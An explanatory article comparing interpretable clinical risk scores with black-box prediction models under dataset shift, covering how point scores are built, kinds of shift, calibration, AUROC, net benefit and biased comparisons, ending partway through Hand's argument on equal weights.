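# Interpretable clinical risk scores and black-box models under dataset shift

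## Risk scores, black-box models and dataset shift

A clinical risk score is a rule for estimating how likely a patient is to have an outcome such as death, sepsis or stroke within a stated time. Researchers build these rules from the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. The simplest kind is the point score, in which a clinician adds up whole-number points for features such as age or diabetes and uses a table to convert the total into a risk. A point score is an interpretable model, meaning that a person can follow its whole calculation. Short regressions and small decision trees are also interpretable. A black-box model also estimates risk, but people cannot follow its calculation, either because it is too complex or because the model's owner keeps it secret.

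Researchers fit all these models to one group of patients, but clinicians use them on another, such as next year's patients at the same hospital or this year's at a different one. Dataset shift is any difference between the two sets of data, and it can make any of the models less accurate. One common argument for simple models is that they lose less accuracy under dataset shift. Another is that people can read them, notice a fault and correct it, however much accuracy they lose. The two arguments need different evidence, so anyone overseeing an AI system in high-stakes use has reason to assess them separately.

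Some scores directly determine a patient's care. Nurses across Britain's National Health Service calculate one of them, NEWS2 (the National Early Warning Score), by adding up points for bedside measurements. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) classes a total of 0 to 4 as low risk, to be managed by the ward team. A total of 5 or 6 requires an urgent response, and 7 or more requires an emergency team with critical-care skills. A single measurement that scores 3 requires an urgent ward review even if the total is low. The college's *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) also uses the total to set how often nurses must repeat the measurements, at least every 12 hours at zero and at least hourly at five or more. The charts turn the total into a risk category and then an action, without giving a percentage.

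EuroSCORE II and QRISK3 are regression equations calculated by computer. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying after heart surgery, and *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* explains that health services use it as a benchmark for the quality of surgical units. Its first version came to overestimate deaths over time. QRISK3 estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. NICE, which writes treatment guidance for the health service in England, tells doctors to offer a daily statin to people whose QRISK3 result is 10% or more. Near that threshold, an error of two or three percentage points can change whether a person is offered a statin.

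### How a point score is made

Most point scores are derived from a regression model. Logistic regression, the usual choice for a yes-or-no outcome, gives each predictor a coefficient. To calculate a patient's risk, one multiplies each predictor's value by its coefficient, adds the products to a constant called the intercept to get z, and converts z into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). z is the logarithm of the odds of the outcome. *Visualizing Risk Prediction Models* works through such an equation from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of heart disease. The equation has seven predictors, and most people will not do that much arithmetic at a bedside.

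The Framingham researchers devised a way to convert such equations into points. *A method to construct a points system to predict cardiovascular disease* (Palazón-Bru, Carbayo-Herencia et al., 2016) summarises the steps. The version it describes starts from a Cox model, a regression for the time until an event, but the logic is the same. The method divides each continuous predictor into bands and gives each band a reference value, usually the midpoint. One band of each predictor is the base and earns no points. The points for every other band are its distance from the base in regression units, divided by a constant B and rounded to the nearest whole number. B is the regression effect that one point represents. Finally, the method calculates the risk for each possible total by multiplying the total by B and putting the result back into the regression formula.

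An invented logistic regression predicts death within 30 days from three yes-or-no factors. The coefficients are 0.7 for factor A, 1.1 for B and 0.4 for C, and the intercept is −3.5. If one point stands for 0.35, A is worth exactly 2 points (0.7 / 0.35), B is worth 3.14, which rounds to 3, and C is worth 1.14, which rounds to 1. For a patient with all three factors, the regression gives z = −3.5 + 2.2 = −1.3, a risk of 21.4%. The score gives 6 points, so z = −3.5 + 6 × 0.35 = −1.4, a risk of 19.8%.

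| Factors present | Points | Risk from the regression | Risk from the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| C | 1 | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| A | 2 | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| B, or A and C | 3 | 8.3% | 7.9% |
| B and C | 4 | 11.9% | 10.9% |
| A and B | 5 | 15.4% | 14.8% |
| A, B and C | 6 | 21.4% | 19.8% |

The points never give the higher figure here because both roundings happen to go down. With other coefficients, the roundings could go up or partly cancel.

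The choice of B is a matter of convenience. The Framingham researchers generally let one point equal the effect of five years of ageing, and the SweDen score for death in the year after a heart attack uses the same convention. In *Patient-oriented risk score for predicting death 1 year after myocardial infarction*, a year of age has a coefficient of 0.078, so B is 5 × 0.078, or 0.39. A 78-year-old is in the age band with midpoint 77, twenty years above the base of 57, and gets 4 points. Diabetes has a coefficient of 0.515, or 1.32 points, which rounds to 1. Rounding therefore reduces the weight of diabetes from the equivalent of 6.6 years of ageing to five. The age bands also lose information, since a 75-year-old and a 79-year-old get the same points although the older patient's rate of death is about 37% higher by the regression.

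Other makers set B to the smallest coefficient, so that the weakest predictor is worth one point. *Predicting the occurrence of major adverse cardiac events within 30 days* does this for patients about to have vascular surgery. Diabetes has the smallest coefficient, 0.7262, and earns 1 point, a certain type of operation earns 1, and a raised level of a blood marker of heart strain earns 3. Totals from 0 to 5 correspond to risks from 2.49% to 49.10%. The software package *AutoScore* automates the same division and rounding. Some makers then fit a second logistic regression with the total as its only input, and read the risks from that. *Development and Internal Validation of the Soluble ST2, Age, and Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate–Heart Failure Score* does this. The second regression can correct systematic error from rounding, as in the table above, but it still gives the same risk to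 patients whose values fall in the same bands.

*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) describes two newer methods, RiskSLIM and FasterRisk, that skip the rounding and search directly for the small whole numbers that fit the data best. It also argues that even a short score slows people down and makes mistakes more likely if they have to add 5 and subtract 3 under time pressure.

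### From point scores to neural networks

Point scores are at the most interpretable end of a range of models. Next is the regression a score is derived from, which uses exact coefficients and doesn't group values into bands. A regression with six terms requires a calculator, but a reader can follow the whole calculation. With three hundred terms, a reader can still look up each coefficient but will struggle to understand the model as a whole.

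An additive model replaces the regression's single coefficient per predictor with a curve, so that risk can rise steeply at low blood pressure, flatten out, and rise again at high pressure. The model adds up the height of each curve at the patient's value. Explainable boosting machines are a well-known example. A person can inspect each curve, but Georgantas and Richiardi (2026) note in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* that making a prediction still requires a computer.

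A decision tree sorts patients through a series of questions, such as whether systolic blood pressure is below 90 and, if so, whether the patient is over 75. Each path ends in a group of past patients, and the share of them who had the outcome becomes the predicted risk. Unlike additive models, trees can let age matter a lot in one branch and hardly at all in another. A tree five questions deep can have up to 32 groups, and one ten questions deep up to 1,024.

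Random forests and boosted trees combine many trees. A random forest averages the predictions of several hundred trees, each grown on a random sample of the patients, with a random choice of predictors at each question. Boosting builds the trees in sequence. Each new tree is fitted to the errors left by the sum of the earlier ones, and a fraction of its prediction is added to the total. A single tree may be small enough to read, but five hundred trees with overlapping questions are too many to read together.

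A neural network is made of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed curve. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* that a single neuron closely resembles a regression. But a network arranges neurons in layers, with each layer taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The effect of a patient's blood pressure on the final risk then depends on every other value in the record, through thousands of weights or far more.

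The fitting method does not determine where a model falls on this range. Georgantas and Richiardi use boosting, the technique behind some of the most widely used black boxes, but limit each tree to a single question. Many questions recur during boosting, and adding together the points for each repeated question produces a short table. In their table for hospital admission with heart failure, smoking adds 1.1 points and a weakly pumping heart adds 1.9. A strict point score would round these decimals. A model's size affects its interpretability as much as its type does. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, doubts that a single definition of interpretability can cover every field, but recommends models with few terms for data in tables because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once.

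### Complexity and secrecy

Rudin also distinguishes two meanings of "black box". A model may be too complicated for anyone to understand, as most neural networks are, or a company may own it and keep it secret. Rudin's main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American judges use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS takes in more than 130 items but leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to weigh that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know it is missing. Hospitals can buy warning systems on similar terms, such as the Epic Sepsis Model.

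Secrecy and complexity need different remedies. Publishing the table behind a secret point score would make the score an interpretable model, but a researcher who has every weight of a neural network still cannot follow its calculation. The remedy usually offered for complex models is an "explanation", a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin objects that the imitation must be wrong in some cases, because a perfect one would make the original unnecessary.

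An outsider can measure a model's accuracy despite either sort of opacity. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) observe in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that some developers release a black-box model only as a software file or through a server. A hospital with that access can still run the model on its own patients and count the errors, but it cannot look inside the model to see where they come from.

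### Kinds of dataset shift

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) defines three of the standard types of shift in terms of a model's inputs, X, and the outcome, Y. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of X, label shift is a change in how common Y is, and concept shift is a change in the probability of Y given X. Medicine requires a fourth type, a change in how people record X or Y.

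Dataset shift can occur because the patients change. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model developed on hospital admissions and then used in general practice, where people come earlier in the course of a disease and before any referral has filtered them. In the pure form of this shift, only the case mix changes, and patients with the same predictors X have the same risk as before. The shift is harmless if the model captures the relation between X and risk correctly everywhere, but it does damage where the model extrapolates, for instance when a straight line fitted to people in their fifties is used for people of 85.

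The outcome may become more or less common. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes an ovarian tumour study at 17 centres, in which 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% at other centres. If malignant tumours looked the same in both groups of centres, and benign tumours did too, a model developed at the cancer centres would overestimate the odds of malignancy elsewhere by a constant factor of (0.26 / 0.74) / (0.10 / 0.90), or about 3.2. A woman given a 40% risk would really have a risk of about 17%. Because the factor is the same for every patient, a single change to the intercept of a logistic regression removes the error. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) counts prevalence among the easier differences to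 deal with, at least in simple linear models.

The relation between predictors and outcome may also change, and then no such shortcut exists. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) give an example from fertility treatment in *Calibration*. Over about a decade, European clinics moved towards transferring fewer embryos at a time and freezing more for later use. A woman's chance of a live birth, given her age and test results, may therefore differ from the chance estimated from older records. The model's coefficients can then be out of date by different amounts.

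Finally, the records may change while the patients and their diseases stay the same. Butler and colleagues mention a model developed with body mass index measured in a clinic, whose users have only the values patients report. Lasko and colleagues found a subtler difference in laboratory data, where two hospitals that follow the same coding system may file equivalent tests under different codes. The definition of the outcome can also change. When doctors replaced Sepsis-2 with Sepsis-3, which is based on failing organs rather than inflammation, "sepsis" in the records came to cover a different set of patients. Testing patterns can change too, and they carry information because doctors order tests for patients they are worried about. Jeanselme and colleagues study intensive-care patients admitted at weekends, when testing differs from weekdays.

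Mistaking one kind of shift for another leads to the wrong repair. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently there and reweight the data, a standard correction for covariate shift. Reweighting barely helps because the second hospital uses different monitors, which would give different readings for the same patient. The investigators needed to put the two sets of readings on one scale. This difficulty is common. Butler and colleagues consider mixed shifts the normal case in healthcare, and Gardner and colleagues likewise expect almost every real shift to combine the three statistical types in unknown proportions.

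### Testing a model on new patients

Researchers usually find out how a shift has affected a model through external validation, which means running the finished model, unchanged, on patients from another time, place or setting. Riley and colleagues stress that refitting the model to the new patients does not count. Holding back a random part of the original data does not count either. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, call it a mistake to describe the two halves of a random split as independent, because they come from one source. For the same reason, a random split contains no shift to test against. In one example, Riley and colleagues take a regression model for death within 30 days of a heart attack, developed on 2,188 patients in the western United States, and test it on the other 38,642 patients in the same international trial.

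Discrimination is the first thing to measure, usually with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. If two patients died, with predicted risks of 30% and 12%, and three survived, with predicted risks of 20%, 10% and 5%, there are six pairs of one death and one survivor. The patient who died has the higher predicted risk in every pair except that of 12% and 20%, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. In the heart-attack example, the AUROC was 0.81.

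The AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so halving every risk would not change it. It also depends on which patients are in the sample. When patients are similar, their predicted risks are close together and harder to rank, so the AUROC can fall at a new hospital even though the model is as correct there as before.

Calibration concerns the size of the predicted risks. The crudest check compares averages by dividing the number of outcomes that occurred by the number the model predicted. A ratio below 1 means the model predicted too many. Van Calster and colleagues' 2023 paper cites a test of a model that predicts death from COVID-19 in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The pooled ratio was 0.65, so 65 deaths occurred for every 100 the model predicted. Researchers may instead report a calibration intercept, which expresses the same kind of error on the log-odds scale.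 Its ideal value is 0, and negative values mean the predicted risks are too high.

The calibration slope shows whether individual risks are too spread out, which can happen even when their average is right. To estimate it, analysts fit a new logistic regression to the validation data with the model's z as the only predictor, so that the log-odds of the outcome equal γ + S × z, as *External validation of clinical prediction models* explains. The slope, S, should be 1, but in the COVID-19 test it was 0.50. If γ is zero and a model gives two patients risks of 88% and 12% (z = 2 and z = −2), a slope of 0.5 means that their true risks are 73% and 27%. The model ranks them correctly but exaggerates the difference between them. A slope above 1 means that the predicted risks are too close together. The typical cause of a low slope is overfitting, in which a model reproduces chance patterns in the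 data used to develop it. A flexible model fitted to too few patients is especially prone to overfitting.

A model can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. In the heart-attack example, the ratio of observed to predicted deaths looked excellent at 1.01, but the slope was 0.72. In the same paper's second example, on the return of breast cancer within five years, the slope was acceptable at 1.10, but the ratio was 1.27, so the model's predicted risks were too low across most of the range. The frequency of the disease alone is also not enough to predict the direction of an error. Van Calster and colleagues' 2019 paper describes a model for blocked coronary arteries from centres where 31% of patients had the condition. In Innsbruck, the model over-predicted risk, with an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, even though more patients there (44%) had the condition.

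How much an error matters depends on the predicted risk at which it occurs. For this reason, Riley and colleagues want researchers to draw a calibration curve, which plots observed frequency against predicted risk across the whole range. The curve for the heart-attack model follows the ideal line closely up to a risk of about 15%, and most of the overestimation occurs above 20%. A doctor who acts at a threshold between 5% and 10% would hardly notice the error, and a patient with a predicted risk of 45% and a true risk of 30% would probably get the same treatment at either figure.

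## What counts as holding up better

"Holding up better" under dataset shift can mean any of four things, and a model may do better than another in one sense but worse in a different one. It may be more accurate on the new patients. It may have lost less accuracy, which gives it a smaller shift gap (performance on the new data minus performance on held-out data similar to its development data). Its predicted risks may still be close enough to the observed frequencies to be usable. Or doctors who act on its predictions may make better treatment decisions.

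In a hypothetical example, black-box model A has an AUROC of 0.90 and point score B has an AUROC of 0.80 on held-out patients from the hospital where researchers developed them. At a second hospital, A falls to 0.84 and B to 0.78. The shift gap is −0.06 for A and −0.02 for B, so B has lost less, but A still ranks the second hospital's patients better.

A bad model can have a small gap. A rule that gives every patient the same risk has an AUROC of 0.5 at every hospital, so its gap is zero. The gap matters more to someone who expects further change. Suppose the difference between a third hospital and the first were three times as large as the difference between the second and the first, and the losses grew in proportion. A would then have an AUROC of 0.72 at the third hospital and B 0.74. But losses may not grow in proportion, so a gap measured on one shift is weak evidence about the next.

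AUROCs and the gaps between them also don't show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low. Suppose treatment improves at the second hospital and the event rate (the share of patients who have the outcome) halves. If A and B keep predicting the old risks, both now overestimate risk by a factor of two. Each model still ranks the patients in the same order as before, and A still ranks them better than B, but a doctor shouldn't quote either model's predicted risks to a patient.

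*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) reports errors of this kind in real data. The study compared logistic regression with three tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks trained in advance on simulated tables. In one test on stroke patients, 80% of the development population died or became dependent, compared with 55% of the test population. Every model greatly overestimated the risk, regardless of how many patients it was trained on. Predicted risks from the regression and the three networks were off by 20 to 22 percentage points on average, and recalibration on 500 local patients cut this to about two points. In sepsis data, where the event rate rose from 4.9% to 19%, every model underestimated the risk.

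### Net benefit

Whether such an error harms anyone depends on what doctors do with the risks. Hu (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, names decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, as the common way to assess this. It starts from a treatment threshold, p, the predicted risk at which a doctor begins to treat. A doctor who treats at 10% accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so an unnecessary treatment counts one-ninth as much as a necessary one. In general the weight is p / (1 − p), and the score for a model is its net benefit:

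net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × p / (1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients. Among those at or above the threshold, TP (true positives) is the number who have the outcome, and FP (false positives) is the number who do not. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero.

In the invented hospital below, a model's predicted risks were exactly right until the event rate halved.

| Patients | Predicted risk | Events before the shift | Events after the shift |
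|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2% | 12 | 6 |
| 300 | 12% | 36 | 18 |
| 100 | 52% | 52 | 26 |

With a threshold of 10%, doctors who follow the model after the shift treat 400 patients, of whom 44 have the outcome and 356 do not. The net benefit is 0.044 − 0.356 / 9, or 0.004. If someone halved all the predicted risks, doctors would treat only the last 100 patients, and the net benefit would be 0.026 − 0.074 / 9, or 0.018. Without this correction, the model loses about three-quarters of its possible net benefit, although its AUROC has fallen only from 0.83 to 0.82. With a threshold of 20%, the same error would do no harm, because doctors would treat the same 100 patients with or without the correction. Analysts usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds because a model can be the best choice at some thresholds and not at others.

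A study at two Istanbul hospitals shows how easily the measures disagree. Erdoğan, Yeşil and colleagues trained ten algorithms on 707 patients at one hospital and tested them unchanged on 378 at the other (*External Validation of Clinical Risk Scores and Machine Learning Models*, 2026). The outcome was death or a serious cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack or stroke, within 30 days of non-cardiac surgery. It occurred in 3.8% of patients at the first hospital and 10.1% at the second.

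Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each predictor as a separate piece of evidence, had the highest AUROC at the second hospital, 0.738, but was poorly calibrated. A gradient boosting model had an almost perfect calibration slope of 0.991, but its predicted risks were too low overall. A variant of gradient boosting had the greatest net benefit at the thresholds the researchers considered clinically relevant, and the lowest Brier score, 0.087. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Predicting the average risk of 10% for every patient would have scored 0.090, which is only slightly worse. No algorithm had a significantly higher AUROC than AUB-HAS2, an existing point score. The test included only 38 events, so the order could easily have been different in another sample of patients.

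### Unfair comparisons

Researchers can use the right measure and still credit a model's type with an advantage that came from its training data. They often compare an old score, unchanged since publication, with a model they have just trained on local patients. The new model benefits from recent data from the right population, whether or not it is interpretable. EuroSCORE II is at this disadvantage whenever researchers compare it with a model trained on recent heart operations.

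*Can machine-learning improve cardiovascular risk prediction using routine clinical data?* (Weng, Reps and colleagues, 2017) compared four machine-learning algorithms with an established algorithm from American guidelines, using records from 378,256 patients of British family practices. The study counts logistic regression as one of the four. The difference between that regression and the guideline algorithm therefore reflects newer, local data and a different choice of predictors. Only comparisons among the four new models help show whether a flexible model beats a regression.

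The models being compared may also use different information. QRISK3 uses 22 predictors, while a study of volunteers in the UK Biobank gave its machine-learning models 473. BEHRT, a neural network that reads a patient's history as a sequence of records, also uses facts that no short score includes. If such a model does better, the extra facts may be the reason, and a regression might have used some of them just as well. Extra variables can also hurt performance under shift, because another hospital may record any of them differently.

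Unequal effort is harder to detect from a published paper. Researchers may search hundreds of settings for a neural network and then fit a regression with straight lines and no interactions (terms that let the effect of one predictor depend on another). Trying several black boxes and keeping the best one also tilts the comparison in their favour. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a meta-analysis of 15 studies on death after heart surgery by Benedetto and colleagues, who took the best machine-learning model from each study and found a pooled AUROC of 0.88, against 0.81 for logistic regression. The best of several models will look better than a typical one partly by luck, so some of the 0.07 difference may come from the selection.

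Biased validation overstates performance more for models that overfit more. If researchers choose variables or settings using all the data, including the patients they later test on, a flexible model has more opportunity than a simple one to fit chance patterns in the test patients. Its performance then appears to drop more at a new hospital than the shift alone would cause, because the original estimate was too high.

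The measured loss under shift also depends on whether the starting score comes from training patients or held-out ones. *Peripheral endocrine–nutritional machine learning signature predicts short-term response to neoadjuvant immunochemotherapy* compared ten algorithms that used the same five markers to predict treatment response in 738 patients with stomach cancer. Tree ensembles had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 on their training patients and lost 0.18 to 0.20 on external patients, while logistic regression fell only from 0.873 to 0.830. But a model's score on its training patients partly reflects memorization. On held-out internal patients the regression scored 0.816, so its shift gap was +0.014, a slight improvement. The tree ensembles' large losses show overfitting and can't show how much the move to new patients hurt them. The regression did have the highest external AUROC, which doesn't depend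 on how the gap is measured.

Finally, researchers may mistake the fall in AUROC that comes with a narrower case mix for a new fault in the model. If a specialist hospital admitted only the 400 patients in the table above with predicted risks of 12% and 52%, before any change in the event rate, the AUROC would be 0.72 instead of 0.83, even though every predicted risk would still be exactly right. A change in the event rate can also change the AUROC without any fault in the model. Ebrahim simulated patients whose true risks were known and set the AUROC of a model that predicted those risks perfectly to 0.80 at an event rate of 10%. At rates of 3% and 30%, with the same relative effects of the predictors, a perfect model had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.83.

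Comparing a point score's drop in performance at one hospital with a neural network's drop at another is therefore close to meaningless. Testing both on the same patients solves most of the problem, but some of it remains when the models rely on different predictors. For example, if all the new patients are over 80, a score that depends heavily on age loses much of its ability to rank them by risk, while a model that depends on blood tests may lose little.

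### A design that isolates interpretability

To test whether interpretability itself makes a model more robust, researchers would have to keep everything else the same. They would develop the risk score and the black-box model on the same patients, with the same variables and cut-off date, and tune each with equal effort. They would then test both on the same set of later or different patients and report all four kinds of result. They would also either leave both models unchanged or recalibrate both in the same way on the same schedule, because updating only one would mix the effect of updating with the effect of interpretability.

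Shamsutdinova, Stamate and Stahl (2025), in *Balancing accuracy and Interpretability*, built software that does part of this. It compares Cox regression with two black-box methods for predicting the time until an event, a forest of decision trees and a neural network. It runs each method on the same five-way splits of the data, repeated ten times, and tunes the settings inside the training portion only, so the test patients don't influence them. It can also blend the predictions as (1 − λ) × Cox + λ × black box, and choose the λ between 0 and 1 that ranks patients best. A λ near zero means the black box adds almost nothing to the regression.

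In simulated data with nonlinear effects or interactions, the black-box models did better than Cox regression when they had at least 500 patients. On real tabular clinical data their gains were minimal, and in some cases a regression that shrinks or drops weak predictors closed much of the gap. These comparisons are fair, but they split the data randomly, so they don't test the models under dataset shift. Comparing the same models on patients from a later year or another hospital would do so.

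Restricting a neural network to the same few variables as a point score isolates the effect of the model's form. But a short variable list is part of what makes a point score readable, so a hospital deciding which model to install also needs a separate comparison in which the network uses the whole patient record.

### Machine learning and regression, 2016 to 2026

The best-known attempt to separate fair from unfair comparisons, now mainly of historical interest, is *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019). The reviewers found 71 studies published between January 2016 and August 2017 that compared the two approaches on clinical data, and took 282 pairs of AUROCs from 58 of them. They marked a pair as having a high risk of bias if any of five problems was present or could not be ruled out: faulty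 validation, different predictors, different handling of continuous variables, variable selection for only one model, or a correction for rare outcomes in only one model.

Across the 145 pairs at low risk of bias, the average difference in AUROC between machine learning and regression was zero on the log-odds scale used in the review, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.18. If regression had an AUROC of 0.80, this interval would correspond to an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.83 for machine learning. In the 137 pairs at higher risk of bias, the average difference favored machine learning by 0.34, which would raise an AUROC of 0.80 to about 0.85. The two sets of studies may have differed in other ways, so bias may not explain all of machine learning's apparent advantage.

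The regressions in these studies were often crude. Only seven of the 71 studies examined whether effects were curved, and 63 did not mention interactions. The black-box models were also dated, since 22 of the 26 studies with neural networks used a single hidden layer. The main limitation for judging robustness is that only seven studies used any external validation, usually a split by date. Fifty-six did not address calibration, and one measured clinical usefulness with a decision curve. The review is good evidence that machine learning had no general advantage in AUROC on ordinary tabular clinical data around 2016, but it provides almost no evidence about which kind of model holds up better under dataset shift.

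Hu accepts the result for AUROC but argues that researchers should stop looking for an overall winner, because which model does better depends on the number of patients, the number of predictors, the shape of their effects and the quality of the records. Hu also cites work suggesting that a random forest may need more than 20 times as many events per candidate predictor as a regression to perform stably. Clifton, Powell and colleagues (2026) also say the choice depends on the problem in *When to and when not to use machine learning in risk prediction models*, a comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They offer practical guidance on making that choice and give major advances in methods as a reason to reopen an old debate.

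Most black boxes need many patients, but the newer foundation models in Ebrahim's study learned general patterns before they were given any patient data. With 200 simulated patients and an event rate of 10%, the logistic regression had calibration slopes of about 0.72 to 0.75, so its predicted risks were too extreme, and all three networks had slopes closer to 1. The advantage shrank as the samples grew. In 36 or 37 of the 48 main scenarios, depending on the network, the slopes were as close to 1 as the regression's, within margins that Ebrahim had fixed in advance. A neural network is therefore no longer necessarily worse calibrated than a regression on a small dataset, although none of the networks held up when the event rate changed in the stroke and sepsis data.

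### Different risks for the same patient

Two models can do equally well on a whole population and still disagree about individuals. Li, Sperrin and colleagues (*Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models in predicting clinical risks*, *BMJ*, 2020) applied 19 methods to the records of 3.66 million patients from 391 general practices in England to estimate the risk of cardiovascular disease within ten years. The methods included QRISK3, other regressions, random forests and neural networks, and all but one used QRISK3's predictors. All had C statistics (which measure the same kind of ranking as AUROCs) of about 0.87 and Brier scores of about 0.03.

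For patients whose QRISK3 risk was around 10%, one random forest gave risks from 2.9% to 9.2%, and one neural network gave 2.4% to 7.2%. NICE's threshold for statins is also 10%, so the choice of model could decide whether a patient was offered statins. Of the 223,815 patients whose QRISK3 risk was above 7.5%, the threshold used in the study, 57.8% would fall below it with another model. The models' predictions differed most for high-risk patients, and they differed by a similar amount when the models were developed in some regions of England and tested in others.

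Much of the disagreement arose because most of the machine-learning models recorded everyone without a known event as healthy, including patients who left their practice or died of something else before the ten years were up. These patients are censored, meaning that nobody knows whether they would have had the outcome by the end of the period. Survival models, such as the Cox regression behind QRISK3, count each patient only for the time they were under observation. If the true ten-year risk is 20% and half of the patients leave after five years, roughly half of the leavers' events go unrecorded, and a model that counts those patients as healthy learns a risk of about 15%. The calibration plots showed that such models substantially underestimated the risk, which was not apparent from the nearly identical Brier scores.

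Excluding the censored patients did not solve the problem. It reduced the sample from 3.66 million to 0.45 million and made it older, because young people change practices more often. The models also still disagreed, so censoring explains why many of the predicted risks were too low but does not explain all the disagreement. Dataset shift can make the error from censoring worse. If a model counts patients who leave as healthy, its error depends on how many leave, which differs between a university town and a village.

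Li and colleagues conclude that explainable survival models such as QRISK3 are preferable. Their evidence supports using survival models more strongly than it supports using explainable ones. Ordinary logistic regression is as easy to interpret as QRISK3, but it ignored censoring, and one version predicted risks of only 2.2% to 5.8% for patients whose QRISK3 risk was about 10%. Random survival forests are black boxes that handle censoring correctly, but the software available in 2020 could not fit one to as many patients as the study included.

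## The statistical argument that simple models last longer

Most of the comparisons so far tested models on patients much like those in the development data. The best-known argument that simple models lose less accuracy under dataset shift comes from David Hand, a statistician who has worked extensively on consumer lending. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) starts from three premises: simple models capture most of the accuracy that any model could achieve, more complex models get their extra accuracy from fine detail in the development data, and fine detail is more likely to change than the broad pattern. If all three are true, a complex model starts with only a small advantage in accuracy, and a shift will tend to erase it.

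### Diminishing returns

Hand supports the first premise with a formula for a simplified case. Suppose every predictor has the same correlation, t, with the outcome, and every pair of predictors has the same correlation, r. If a linear regression uses d of these predictors, the share of the variance in the outcome that it leaves unexplained is

V(d) = 1 − d × t² / (1 + (d − 1) × r)

Hand's expression is longer but equivalent. When t and r are both 0.5, V is 0.75 with one predictor, 0.667 with two, 0.625 with three and 0.6 with four. The first predictor explains 25% of the variance and the fourth only another 2.5%, although both have the same correlation with the outcome. This is because the predictors overlap, as two blood tests of kidney function do, so the model already has most of the information in a new one. V never falls below 0.5, however many predictors are added. If the predictors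 were uncorrelated with each other (r = 0), each would explain another 25%, and four would explain all of the variance.

The formula is about extra predictors, but a black box may also combine the same predictors in more complicated ways. Hand tested how much that helps on ten randomly sampled public datasets. On each, he compared linear discriminant analysis, which adds up weighted predictors much as logistic regression does, with the most accurate method he could find in the literature. In a dataset on breast tumours, always guessing the more common class is wrong 34.5% of the time. The linear rule is wrong 3.8% of the time and the best method 2.6%, so the linear rule achieves 96% of the best method's improvement over that guess. This share was at least 85% in all ten datasets and over 90% in seven. On a heart-disease dataset, the linear rule equalled the best method.

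The third premise is harder to establish, and Hand argues for it mainly by example. Social and economic factors influence who seeks treatment at a particular hospital, and how old and ill those patients are. The broad pattern in that hospital's records probably holds elsewhere, but the details may reflect its own patients. The definition of the outcome may also change. Lenders often count customers as defaulting when they are three months behind on payments, but might switch to four if economic conditions changed. Some of the effort spent fitting a model very closely to the old definition would then be wasted. Hand admits that a simple model won't necessarily do better in this case, because its performance depends on how the two definitions differ.

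Errors in the recorded outcomes also make a model's fine detail less reliable. If a proportion δ of outcomes is recorded wrongly, both among patients who had the event and among those who didn't, a true risk p appears as (1 − δ)p + δ(1 − p). With 5% of outcomes wrong, a risk of 2% appears as 6.8% and a risk of 10% as 14%, while a risk of 50% stays the same. Patients' risks then look more alike than they are, so small differences between them are harder to estimate.

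This doesn't show that broad patterns always last. A pattern may last because its predictors cause the outcome, but whether they do depends on which variables the model uses, not on how simple it is.

### Why equal weights do nearly as well

In a linear model, the exact weights often matter surprisingly little. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, calls a linear model "proper" if its weights are chosen to predict the outcome as well as possible, as in a regression, and "improper" if they are chosen in another way. The simplest improper model gives every predictor the same weight. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells one of Dawes's examples, a rule that predicts a couple is happy if they have sex more often than they argue. In one dataset, the rule was right about all 12 unhappy couples and 28 of the 30 happy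 ones.

Dawes calls equal weighting "quite robust", but he mainly compares it with human intuition. Equal weights can beat an expert's judgment without beating a regression or a neural network, so his evidence doesn't establish how these models compare under dataset shift.

Hand explains why equal weights come so close to the best ones. With all the predictors on the same scale and coded so that higher values mean higher risk, each patient can be given two totals, one with equal weights and one with any other set of non-negative weights that add up to 1. Each predictor also has an average correlation with all the predictors, including its correlation of 1 with itself. The correlation between the two totals can't be lower than the smallest of these averages. If four predictors all have correlations of 0.5 with one another, the correlation between the totals is at least (1 + 3 × 0.5) / 4, or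 0.625.

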